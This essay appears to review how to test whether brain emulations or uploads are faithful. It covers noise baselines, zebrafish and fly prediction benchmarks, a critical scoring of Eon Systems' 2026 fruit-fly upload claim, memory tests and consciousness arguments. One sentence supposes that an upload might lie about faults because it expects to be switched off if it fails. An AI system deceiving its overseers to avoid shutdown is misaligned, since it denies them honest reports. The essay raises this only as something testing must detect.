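Suppose a neuron fires five times a second at random moments. A perfect model of it fires at the same average rate, but its noise is independent of the real cell's. In any one millisecond, each has a 0.005 chance of firing. They disagree when exactly one of them fires, which happens in

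2 × 0.005 × 0.995 ≈ 1% of milliseconds.

Scored millisecond by millisecond, a model that never fires is wrong only when the real neuron fires, which is 0.5% of the time. It makes half as many errors as the perfect model.

Real neurons are usually less random than this, and some respond to a sudden stimulus at almost the same moment every time. A fair test requires the model to be as precise as the cell. The experimenter presents the same stimulus 50 times, measures how closely the cell's responses agree with one another, and measures how closely the model's responses agree with the cell's. If the two figures match, and the model's responses vary as much as the cell's, the differences between model and cell are no larger than the cell's own noise.

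Statistical agreement means that the model produces the same patterns of activity with the same probabilities under the same conditions. Linssen and Koene list several measures to compare, including how often neurons fire, the distribution of gaps between spikes, the correlations between cells, and the responses to outside stimuli. They recommend using many of them because there is no simple way to compare two systems with so many parts.

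Average firing rates alone are a weak test. Suppose neurons A and B each fire on half the trials, and a third neuron fires only when both do. If A and B always fire together in the real brain, the third neuron also fires on half the trials. If they fire independently in the model, it fires on only a quarter, even though A and B have the right average rates.

*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports that its model's average predicted spike probabilities closely matched the observed averages. This check is useful, but a program that always predicted each neuron's long-run average would also pass it. The model's average error in predicting the next step was under 0.02, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an error that small is easy to achieve for neurons that rarely fire.

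Testing an upload also requires deciding which statistics matter, and that depends partly on what people value in the original. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, points out that one could describe the brain as computing whether its total number of synapse activations is odd or even. People would mind if an upload lost the original's kindness, but not if it got this calculation wrong.

### Predicting activity in small animals

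Public tests already require models to predict held-out brain activity. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in one larval zebrafish, made over about two hours under nine visual conditions that included drifting stripes, flashes and darkness. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next half-minute for every neuron. Its score is its average error.

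The researchers compared the models with two baselines. One predicts that each neuron will continue at its recent average. The other, the stimulus baseline, predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repetitions of the stimulus. Most models beat the baselines on average across conditions. But when models received only four seconds of activity, 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline at the end of the half-minute. Models that received four minutes of activity did better.

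Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, tested predictions in fish, mice and worms. They defined the score as

1 − (the model's squared error / the squared error from copying the last observed value).

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than assuming nothing would change, and 1 is perfect. Their own model, POCO, predicts each neuron from its past and from the activity of the other recorded neurons. A simpler version uses only the neuron's own past. These are the results for individual neurons, from models trained on several recordings at once:

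| Recordings | Neurons per recording | Seconds ahead | POCO | Own past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larvae, Ahrens laboratory | 77,000 | 8 | 0.429 | 0.417 |
| Zebrafish larvae, Deisseroth laboratory | 11,000 | 15 | 0.251 | 0.254 |
| Mice, Harvey laboratory | 1,600 | 3 | 0.420 | 0.409 |
| Worms, Zimmer laboratory | 126 | 6 | 0.364 | 0.348 |
| Worms, Flavell laboratory | 136 | 9 | 0.213 | 0.274 |

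The simpler model ignores every connection in the brain and scores about as well, or better. A good score on this test is very weak evidence that a model has the right connections. This is probably partly because the glow of calcium sensors changes slowly, which makes it easy to predict from its own past. Information from other neurons helped more when Duan and colleagues condensed each fish's activity into 512 broad patterns. On the Deisseroth recordings, POCO then scored 0.525 and the simpler model 0.417.

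It is also hard to know how good 0.43 is. Lueckmann and colleagues note that even a perfect model would make some errors, because brains are partly random, and that nobody knows how large those errors would be. Repeating a stimulus gives a rough estimate of the randomness, but the estimate is probably too high. A fish may respond differently the second time because it is tired, and a faithful model that started in the same state would reproduce that change.

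Averaging a model's errors over the whole brain can also hide where the model fails. In ZAPBench, errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably contributes to learning and memory. A human upload with the same pattern of errors could score well on average but have a poor memory.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) applied automatically written programs to the same benchmark. One program learned a correction signal for the whole system, which partly compensated for the unfinished wiring diagram. This is a sensible way to improve predictions, but a model can do it without reproducing the fish's connections.

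A more informative test for an upload would be whether the model fits one individual better than others. A model of fish A should predict A's held-out activity better than a model of fish B does. If it doesn't, it has captured only what zebrafish have in common. Neurons in different fish don't correspond one to one, so researchers would have to compare small regions or cell types rather than individual neurons.

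### Making the same change to both

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) examines how accurate predictions can come from the wrong mechanism. The researchers used a simulated zebrafish, so they knew every connection in the circuit they were trying to recover. The circuit's 36 units convert moving images into commands to swim or turn.

Researchers used an AI-guided search to write and improve hundreds of candidate models. They trained the models on three patterns of visual motion and tested them on later stretches of the same three patterns. The best model's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but the model was much less accurate on a fourth pattern.

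The researchers could see why by changing each unit slightly and measuring the effect on the others. In the real circuit, one group of units responds to signals from an earlier stage of visual processing. The best model made little use of those signals and had connections within that group that the real circuit lacks, so it relied on memory where the fish relies on vision. When the researchers pushed the units to an extreme state and let them recover, the model also oscillated in ways the real circuit didn't.

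In a second search, they specified which connections existed but not their strengths. The best resulting model did much better on the fourth pattern and correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit. Its error in the effects of one unit on another was more than 30 times smaller, and its error in the recovery test was more than five times smaller.

This is encouraging for uploads, since a scan would provide a list of connections. But the simulated fish was an easy case, because the researchers could observe every unit in the circuit without measurement noise and their list of connections was correct. In the living worms that Randi and colleagues studied, fitting the strengths of the known connections still gave poor predictions, partly because some signals bypass the wiring.

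Another result from the simulated fish shows that a correct model can fail a test if the testers don't give it the inputs that the animal received. When the researchers removed the true model's visual input, its activity died away, so its predictions were worse than assuming that each unit would stay at its average.

One team could silence chosen neurons in a real animal before the scan and keep the results secret. The modellers would build and freeze their model, and only then learn which neurons to silence in it. Correct predictions of the changes in activity and behaviour could hardly come from memorising the animal's normal habits.

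In a healthy person, doctors could alter brain activity only with magnetic pulses through the skull, anaesthetics or lack of sleep. Patients with implanted electrodes could provide a little more evidence. All of these methods affect either many cells at once or only a few places, so most of the finer evidence would have to come from other brains.

### A battery of tests within a budget

Linssen and Koene propose measuring fidelity through a broad set of tests, some of brain activity and others of what the person can do. They define it as how closely the upload's profile of results matches the original's. Modellers would then look for the version with the highest fidelity that they can afford. In symbols, they choose a model m to

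maximise F(m), subject to C(m) ≤ B,

where F is fidelity, C is the cost of gathering the data and building and running the model, and B is the budget. A developer might spend the same amount on more precise numbers or on dividing each neuron into more compartments. It isn't obvious which would help more, so the developer would build both versions and test them.

The suggested tests include the N-back task, which tests working memory. The person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. In a Stroop task, which tests the ability to ignore a distraction, the person sees the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour. Other tests cover planning, language, movement, social understanding, professional expertise and personal memories.

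An upload should match the original person's test results, including the bad ones. If the person has dyslexia, the upload should have it too. An upload that reads faster than the person is less faithful, even if it is more useful to an employer.

Combining the results into one score is hard. Consider two invented uploads that cost the same:

| Upload | Skills | Memories | Character | Plain average |
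|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 72 | 90 | 86 |
| B | 84 | 92 | 82 | 86 |

If his family counts memories twice, A scores 82.5 and B scores 87.5. If an employer counts skills twice, A scores 88.5 and B scores 85.5. Arithmetic can't determine which weights are right. The choice of tests also sets weights unintentionally. A battery with ten tests of working memory and one of personal memory counts working memory ten times as heavily, unless someone corrects for the overlap.

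An average also allows a strength to offset a severe failure, but excellent arithmetic shouldn't make up for no longer recognising one's children. It would be safer to set a minimum score for each area and use an overall score only to compare uploads that meet every minimum. Linssen and Koene themselves want legal and ethical standards to include a minimum set of tests, though they say researchers haven't agreed on which tests to include or what scores are adequate.

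If developers adjust the model until it passes the proposed battery of tests, it may get better at those tests and nothing else. The developers also need a second set of tests that they don't see until they have finished adjusting the model. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient to show that an upload is faithful.

### Scoring against the person's own consistency

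Suppose, with invented figures, that a man gives the same answer as before to 85% of questions when he takes a test again. This is his retest ceiling, and a faithful upload can't be expected to agree with him more often than he agrees with himself. His sibling matches his answers 65% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how much agreement comes from shared background and common sense. The upload matches 80%. It has therefore covered

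(80 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 15/20 = three quarters

of the gap between the sibling and the man himself.

The raw score of 80% makes the upload look more faithful than it is, because a different person gets 65%. The three-quarters figure is imprecise. If the upload answered 400 questions, chance alone could easily move its score by four percentage points either way, so it might have covered anything from 55% to 95% of the gap, even if the other two figures were exact. With 10,000 questions, the range would narrow to about 71% to 79%.

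It also matters which answers make up the missing five percentage points, which come to 20 answers on a test of 400 questions. If they are scattered among trivial questions about food and films, they may not matter much, but the same score could come from 20 misses about his daughter, which would mean something is seriously wrong.

A model can even beat the ceiling without being faithful. Suppose every question has two possible answers and the man gives his usual one 92% of the time. Two sittings agree when he gives the usual answer both times or the unusual one both times:

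0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85%

A program that always gave his usual answer would agree with him 92% of the time and, by the formula above, cover 135% of the gap. It would score this high because its answers never vary, much as the silent neuron scored well because it never fired at the wrong moment. Testers should therefore ask the upload the same questions several times, restoring the saved state in between, and check that its answers vary about as much as his did.

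### Memories and character

Before the scan, the person being uploaded could write questions about several hundred memories they have never told anyone, and seal the answers. After the scan, an examiner who hasn't seen the answers would ask the upload the questions. Correct answers would be strong evidence that the information came from the person's brain, since the only other record was sealed. The examiner should also ask about invented events. If the upload claims to remember a holiday that never happened, some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses.

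The upload should forget and misremember roughly as the man did. He should therefore answer some of the sealed questions again before the scan, so that the examiner knows how many details the man forgets in a few months. If he always misremembered the colour of his first bicycle, an upload that makes the same mistake does better than one that gives the right colour.

This test only samples his memory. If the upload recalls 285 of 300 events and he would also have recalled about 285, it has probably kept most memories of that kind. It could still have lost all knowledge of one friend if no question involved her. Choosing events at random from different years and relationships makes such a gap easier to catch.

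Questionnaires are a poor way to test character, because people describe themselves as more patient and generous than they are. Testers could instead record how much money the original person gives away, whether he keeps inconvenient promises, and how he treats someone who has insulted him. Relatives could then rate recordings of him and of the upload without knowing which is which.

Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an upload might change someone's personality and goals. They suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload starts, before its new life has changed it much. This helps to separate errors in the model from later changes, but it tests the upload at what may be the most frightening moment of its existence. A second round a few weeks later would help testers distinguish temporary shock from lasting change.

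### Rare failures and slow ones

An upload that makes no serious error in 300 tests may still make one in every hundred decisions. If its true failure rate is 1%, its chance of getting through all 300 is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

If an upload passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n by the *rule of three*. For 300 tests, that is 1%. If the upload fails one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

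The tests have to be independent, so asking 300 identical copies the same question, with the same random numbers, counts as one test. Asking 300 different questions about family disputes is better, but the results apply only to situations like the ones tested, so they give little information about how the upload would handle a bribe. The testers also have to decide what counts as a serious failure before they see the results, or they will be tempted to excuse some failures.

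Some failures show up only in long tests. An upload that couldn't form new memories might still do very well on its first afternoon. Testers should teach it a new language or card game and check what it remembers after a day, a month and a year. If the upload runs at ten times normal speed, it can live through that year in about five weeks.

The original is no longer alive to show how he would have changed over that year, so the best substitute is a record of how much he changed in the year before the scan. If his political opinions shifted slightly before the scan and the upload's reverse completely, the testers should suspect a fault. They could also run several copies in similar surroundings, each with different random numbers. If every copy becomes more suspicious of other people, the likely cause is a flaw in the model, though life as an upload might have made the original more suspicious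 too.

### What conversation can't reveal

An imitation model can pass many conversation tests, because developers train it to produce what the person would probably say. The person's friends may be weak examiners, because they tend to ask about things they did together, and his messages to them may be in the training data.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano proposed a more demanding version. One system builds the model and tries to fool an equally capable examiner, a second system that learns to distinguish the model's responses from the original's. If the examiner can't learn to tell them apart, the model is adequate. He called this a natural starting point with many subtleties. A powerful examiner would probably notice things that friends miss, but it would still be judging outputs, so a sufficiently good simulation could pass. The examiner would also need enough examples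 of the original's behaviour, and destructive scanning limits how many are available.

The sealed memories are better at exposing an imitation model because they test information that it never received. Testers can also examine the system's internal workings. Severe damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, prevents people from forming many kinds of new memory. Silencing the simulated hippocampus should have the same effect on an upload, whereas an imitation model has no simulated hippocampus.

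The upload's own opinion is weaker evidence than it might seem. Suppose a scanning error has dulled both its sense of smell and its memories of smells. Coffee now smells exactly as the upload remembers, so the upload will sincerely say that nothing has changed. Similarly, an upload who loves his wife less might also remember having loved her less. Some stroke patients make a comparable mistake when they sincerely insist that they can move a paralyzed arm.

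An upload's report that something is wrong deserves investigation, but it doesn't prove a fault. The upload may be frightened, or may notice ordinary forgetfulness for the first time because everyone keeps asking about its memory. It may also have reasons to lie, such as expecting the operators to switch it off if it fails. Linssen and Koene note that people taking psychological tests exaggerate, get defensive or answer carelessly, and that test designers can include questions to detect this. Such questions may reveal that an upload is lying, but they won't reveal a sincere mistake.

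### Testing parts instead of minds

If uploads are conscious, which no test in this plan can establish, testing one may harm someone. If the operators restore an upload to a saved state for each of 30,000 tests and delete each run afterwards, they may create and end a person 30,000 times. They could instead keep one upload running and give it all the tests in sequence, but it would remember earlier tests and get tired of them, so the results would no longer be independent. If they stored each run instead of deleting it, they could resume it later, but that wouldn't undo any suffering during the test.

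Yudkowsky considered an extreme version of this problem, in which a powerful AI asked to upload someone might check its method by watching millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each. That could amount to creating and killing millions of people. He would prefer the AI to check only small parts, from single neurons and synapses up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns, which are small cylinders of cortex containing thousands of neurons each. If the parts are faithful enough, one could be confident that a whole brain made of them would be faithful too, without running one.

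He also saw the main weakness of this approach, which is that each part can be within its permitted error while all the errors point in the same direction. His example is synapses that all release slightly too much serotonin, a neuromodulator that affects mood. Each change might be no larger than ordinary noise, but together they could change someone's character.

Shared bias is a problem here too, as it is with uploads used as judges. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 1%. Random errors would mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by only 0.01%, but errors in the same direction would shift it by the full 1%.

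Testers can catch some of these shared errors by pooling their results. Suppose the amount of serotonin released varies by 50% from one synapse to the next. A 1% excess is then invisible at any single synapse. But the average over 62,500 synapses has a random error of only

50% / √62,500 = 0.2%,

so a shared excess of 1% would stand out clearly. The testers should therefore set one limit for the error in each part and a much stricter limit for the average error.

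Testers still have to choose what to average. If the model has 1% too much serotonin in one region and 1% too little in another, the average over the whole brain is correct but both regions are wrong. With hundreds of chemicals, many cell types and many regions, there are too many combinations to check. Some faults also appear only in large networks. Two cortical columns can't fall asleep or resent someone, and even if both are modeled perfectly, testing them can't reveal that the tracing software lost an axon halfway across the brain.

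Researchers could find out how far to trust component tests by emulating many fish or mice, testing the components of each emulation, and then testing how the whole animal behaves. If 60 emulations passed the component tests and all 60 then behaved faithfully, the rule of three implies that up to about one in twenty emulations that pass the component tests could still behave unfaithfully. The tests might also harm the emulated animals, and researchers can't use mice to check the circuits that people use for language.

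## Judging a real claim: the fruit fly models of 2026

On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced that Eon Systems had uploaded a fruit fly. A video released shortly before showed a virtual fly walk towards banana slices, stop to clean its antennae and then eat. Millions of people saw the claim, and neuroscientists soon disputed it. Eon had built the fly almost entirely from published parts, so outsiders could work out how much each part contributed.

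### The brain model

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that Eon used as the fly's brain. The model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections, taken from FlyWire's map of an adult female's brain. The neurons are all leaky integrate-and-fire units that differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Software had predicted from the microscope images which neurons excite and which inhibit. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that is the same for the whole brain. With the published values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

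That constant was the only number the researchers tuned. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart, so the model's basic response to sugar was partly built in. The real predictions were about which other neurons take part and what activating or silencing them does.

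The researchers checked these predictions in living flies, mostly by using light to switch neurons on or off. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the researchers activated them in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar, but strong sugar still triggered the response, as the model had predicted. The researchers also tested two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. Someone who only counted synapses would probably have expected both groups to do so.

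Some of the model's failures have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. In the model, every neuron is already silent at rest, so silencing one changes nothing. The model also failed to reproduce the role of a cell type called Usnea, which may depend on a neuropeptide.

### The 91% and 95% figures

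Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The same figure appears in the 2024 paper, where 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. But Shiu and colleagues tested a brain model without a body, and some of their predictions concerned neural activity rather than behaviour. Neither Andregg's announcement nor Eon's later technical account includes measurements comparing the virtual fly's behaviour with a living fly's.

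Nearly two-thirds of the 164 predictions came from one experiment. The researchers activated 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the segment that MN9 controls moved.

| | Moved in living flies | Did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. This is probably the source of Eon's claim, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the brain model predicted "motor behavior" with 95% accuracy. If so, the claim is based on only one movement of one mouthpart.

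Most cell types don't cause this movement, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. But the model found 10 of the 14 cell types that do cause it, with only one false alarm. Excluding this experiment, the model got about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions right, or 84%.

Shiu and colleagues also tested whether the real wiring mattered by randomly shuffling the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. This is good evidence that the wiring matters, though the comparison somewhat favours the real brain because the researchers had tuned their constant on it. A stricter control would retune the constant for each shuffled brain.

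### What Eon added

Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system worked. Eon connected the brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Contact with virtual sugar activates the model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few of the model's output neurons, sends commands to the body and updates what the fly senses.

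The commands are simple. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, another group starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. Controllers that developers had already trained to walk by imitating real flies then move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but the leg movements that make the video so lifelike come from the trained controllers, which correspond to the engine.

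In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord, help turn the brain's commands into movement. Eon's fly had none of them. The cord also does more than relay signals. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes anatomical evidence that local loops of neurons control the body parts, with only weak connections from the central brain.

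Eon listed many other omissions. Its fly cannot learn and largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger, although hunger changes how a living fly reacts to food. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain. The team chose many of the links between neurons and movements by hand. It also fed activity from a published model of the fly's visual system into the brain, but called this activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour.

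The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part.

### The objections and the defence

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading and Eon's behaviour reprehensible. He argued on X that researchers have the fly's wiring but still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which may take decades. In his view, a real upload would have more than 100,000 neurons behaving as they do in a living fly doing the same things.

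The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* focuses on the simulated body, which can hide the brain's mistakes. The walking controllers turn badly timed signals into regular steps, so even a random number generator might appear to move like a fly. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A program with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the flickering neurons shown beside the fly in the video came from the visual model, not from the model that chose its actions.

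Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues used a "digital sphinx" to demonstrate the problem. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains, they made a neural network based on a worm's connectome control a virtual fly's body. The sphinx adds to the evidence that realistic movement doesn't require a fly's brain. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model contributed nothing, because Brunton's team used deep learning, while Eon chose its links by hand.

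Connecting the models was useful work, because some faults appear only when a brain's actions change what it senses next. Eon's best defence, though, is its technical account, in which it credits the earlier researchers, calls the fly a work in progress and denies having proved that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour. Andregg's announcement also included caveats, such as the fly's inability to form long-term memories. But these caveats contradict the headline, which far more people read.

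Andregg told The Verge that he doesn't see uploading as binary and that it has different levels. On that view, Eon's fly could count as a "partial upload", but this term has no lower limit. It would also cover the 2024 brain model before Eon gave it a body, and any other model that uses some measured wiring. "Partial emulation" is a better description, provided the developers state which functions work. An upload is also supposed to copy an individual. The wiring came from one fly, but Eon presented no evidence that its model behaves more like that fly than like any other.

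### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, programmers began connecting a model of a different fly to video games. Google Research and Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, had released a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections, according to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026). Because it includes the nerve cord, modellers can follow signals to the motor neurons, which Eon couldn't do.

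Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project in which images from the shooting game Doom stimulate sensory neurons and the resulting activity controls the game. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells. In a video of a similar project, Super Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. A third simulated fly swings two swords at approaching blocks in the rhythm game Beat Saber. According to PlayGround.ru's *Энтузиасты научили цифровую модель мозга мухи играть в Beat Saber*, its developer explained that it mostly waved the swords around because its vision was unfinished and its movements were overtrained on a recorded replay.

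In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly makes little use of what it sees and can't play tracks it wasn't trained on. Other developers train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or train through the connectome itself. Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in such projects. With enough training, a program may learn to play using almost any large network, including one with random connections.

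Leaving out the training is difficult because a connectome doesn't supply the functional parameters. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents an attempt that uses the 2024 model's settings instead. In its setup, a webcam serves as the fly's eyes, and motor neurons drive a small walking machine whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. The Doom and Mario systems lack this feedback from motion sensors. The loop is real, but it doesn't show that the machine responds as a fly would.

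### A model with controls

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran the kind of controls that Eon's video lacked. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept the 2024 model's settings without any training, and put the network in the NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls.

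| What controlled the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Measured wiring with the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's own speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands, replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The rewired network keeps the number of connections each neuron has and whether they excite or inhibit, but changes which neurons they lead to. This preserves much more of the brain's structure than the 2024 shuffle did. The original and rewired networks used the same body, so the body can't explain the difference between 95% and 18%. The replay shows that the fly wasn't just repeating a movement that happened to lead to food.

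The model is still very different from a living fly. A fixed rule turns activity in the leg motor neurons into steps, so the network doesn't have to control each joint. Of 15 pathways with known roles, only 7 met criteria that the researchers had written down in advance. In one of the failures, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump didn't activate the jump's motor neuron in the model, because in living flies the signal also passes through gap junctions that the connectome doesn't include.

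The model could pass a test and still get the behaviour wrong. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated DNa02 on one side, the legs on that side received more drive, as the test required. But this turns the simulated body away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards it. In the smell system, a single odour at first activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5 to 10% in living flies. The researchers had to cut one class of connection to 15% of its original strength to bring the figure into a realistic range.

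### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Evidence offered | Evidence missing | Control that would tell | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring and simple neurons predict which cells drive feeding and grooming (Shiu and colleagues) | 91% of 164 predictions correct | Realistic firing rates, neuromodulation, most other behaviour | Shuffled connection strengths, which the researchers ran | Well supported |
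| The brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy (Human Progress) | Probably 101 of 106 cell types | Any movement except the proboscis's | Always predicting "no", which scores 87% | True of one movement at most |
| The uploaded fly has 91% behaviour accuracy (Andregg) | A figure for the brain model without a body | Measurements of the virtual fly | The same tasks given to living flies | Unsupported |
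| The brain model produces the behaviour in Eon's video | The video and a technical account | Repeated trials, code for the link to the body | The same body driven by shuffled wiring or random signals | Unknown |
| Eon uploaded a fly | All of the above | Nerve cord, learning, internal states, likeness to one fly | A comparison with the scanned fly and with other flies | False |
| A fly's brain plays video games | Videos and developers' descriptions | Good play on unfamiliar levels or tracks | The same training with shuffled wiring, or with the screen blank | Unsupported |
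| The fly's wiring can guide it to odours (Minnick and colleagues) | 95% of sources reached | Natural leg control, replication by others | Rewired network and replayed commands, which the researchers ran | Supported for this task |

### What a convincing fly upload would show

A team that wanted to upload a fly would need a scan of its nerve cord as well as its brain. Andregg says Eon plans to scan both brain and body. The team would have to set and publish the links between neurons and body before testing, so that nobody could later adjust them to make the video look right. It would then run the same body with rewired brains, as Minnick and colleagues did.

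The finished model should be active without anyone stimulating it. A living fly has a compass made of a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. The same should happen in the model. The model should also respond less to sugar after a large meal and learn to avoid an odour paired with a shock.

None of this would distinguish one fly from another, but a memory test could. Researchers could train ten similar flies to avoid one of two odours by pairing it with a shock, tossing a coin for each fly to choose the odour. They would then scan each fly and have modellers build a model of it without knowing how the coin landed. If the scan has captured the memory, each model should avoid the odour its fly learned to avoid, without further training. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024.

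The models might fail this test even if their wiring were perfect, because a fly stores such memories partly by weakening synapses in the mushroom body, and the weakened synapses may look no different under the microscope. If so, the team would have to find a way to measure synaptic strength before it could claim to have uploaded any particular fly.

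## What tests of function leave open: consciousness and survival

An upload could pass every test of function, from single cells to sealed memories, and a woman deciding whether to have her brain scanned still wouldn't know whether the upload would have any experiences. If it did, she wouldn't know whether it would be her or somebody else who remembers her life.

### The argument from gradual replacement

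In defending the view that uploads can be conscious, Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a computer could have experiences. But nobody knows how a mass of neurons could have them either, and he sees no difference in principle that favours the neurons. To go further, he turns to gradual uploading and supposes that every replacement works perfectly. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Replace one neuron. Its neighbours receive the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain carries on unchanged.
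2. Continue until no neurons are left. At every stage the woman behaves as she would have done anyway, and says that she is conscious.
3. Along the way, her consciousness must vanish at a single replacement, fade over many, or remain throughout.
4. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron, or one part of a neuron, would make the difference between full experience and none. That is very hard to believe.
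5. If it faded, there might be a stage at which she saw only shades of grey but described a sunset in full colour and believed every word. That is hard to believe too.
6. So her consciousness probably remains, and the finished upload has it.

The argument depends most on step 5, which assumes that someone whose mind functions normally can't be badly wrong about her own experience. Stroke patients who deny their paralysis are badly wrong about themselves, but their brain damage has also impaired their ability to notice the mistake. The woman in the argument has no such impairment, which makes her error harder to accept, though still possible. The replacements guarantee that she will say the same things whether or not her experience fades, so anyone who thinks experience depends on more than function should expect this kind of undetectable mistake.

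Asking her wouldn't help. Suppose surgeons connected one living half of her brain to an artificial half. If the artificial half sent the living half the same signals that the original did, she would report seeing both sides of the room whether or not there was any experience in the artificial half. Chalmers predicts that most people will accept conscious uploads once their friends have had parts of their brains replaced and behave normally. He is probably right about what people will believe, but the friends would behave normally whether or not the artificial parts produced experience.

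The argument covers only perfect replacements, which Chalmers assumes are possible. If some part of a neuron's behaviour can't be computed, no computer could run a perfect replacement. If Chalmers is right, small copying errors threaten the woman's memories and character much more than they threaten consciousness. An upload with slightly wrong synaptic strengths doesn't function exactly like her, but it may function exactly like a slightly different brain that would have been conscious.

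### Biological views

Chalmers separates properties that depend only on how a system is organised from properties that depend on what it is made of. For example, a simulated computer really is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. He thinks consciousness depends only on organisation, whereas biological theorists think it is more like wetness and depends on the material.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) challenges the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On a view like this, adding metabolism to the model wouldn't make an upload conscious, because calculating how a cell uses sugar to stay alive doesn't keep any cell alive.

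The philosopher Wang Huaping reaches a similar conclusion through "mortal computation", which can't be separated from the particular hardware that carries it out. He argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in a specific physical system, so copying the system's structure can't transfer it. He adds that there is no point in an upload carrying on if it isn't conscious, and that if it is, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". This last claim needs a separate argument about identity, because a theory of how consciousness arises doesn't determine whose it is.

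Biological theorists struggle to say which feature of life matters. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner replies to Seth that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If the crucial property were self-repair, for example, engineers might build a machine that repairs itself. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a commentary on his article, Seth is open to conscious AI in systems that are in some relevant sense alive.

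### Integrated information theory

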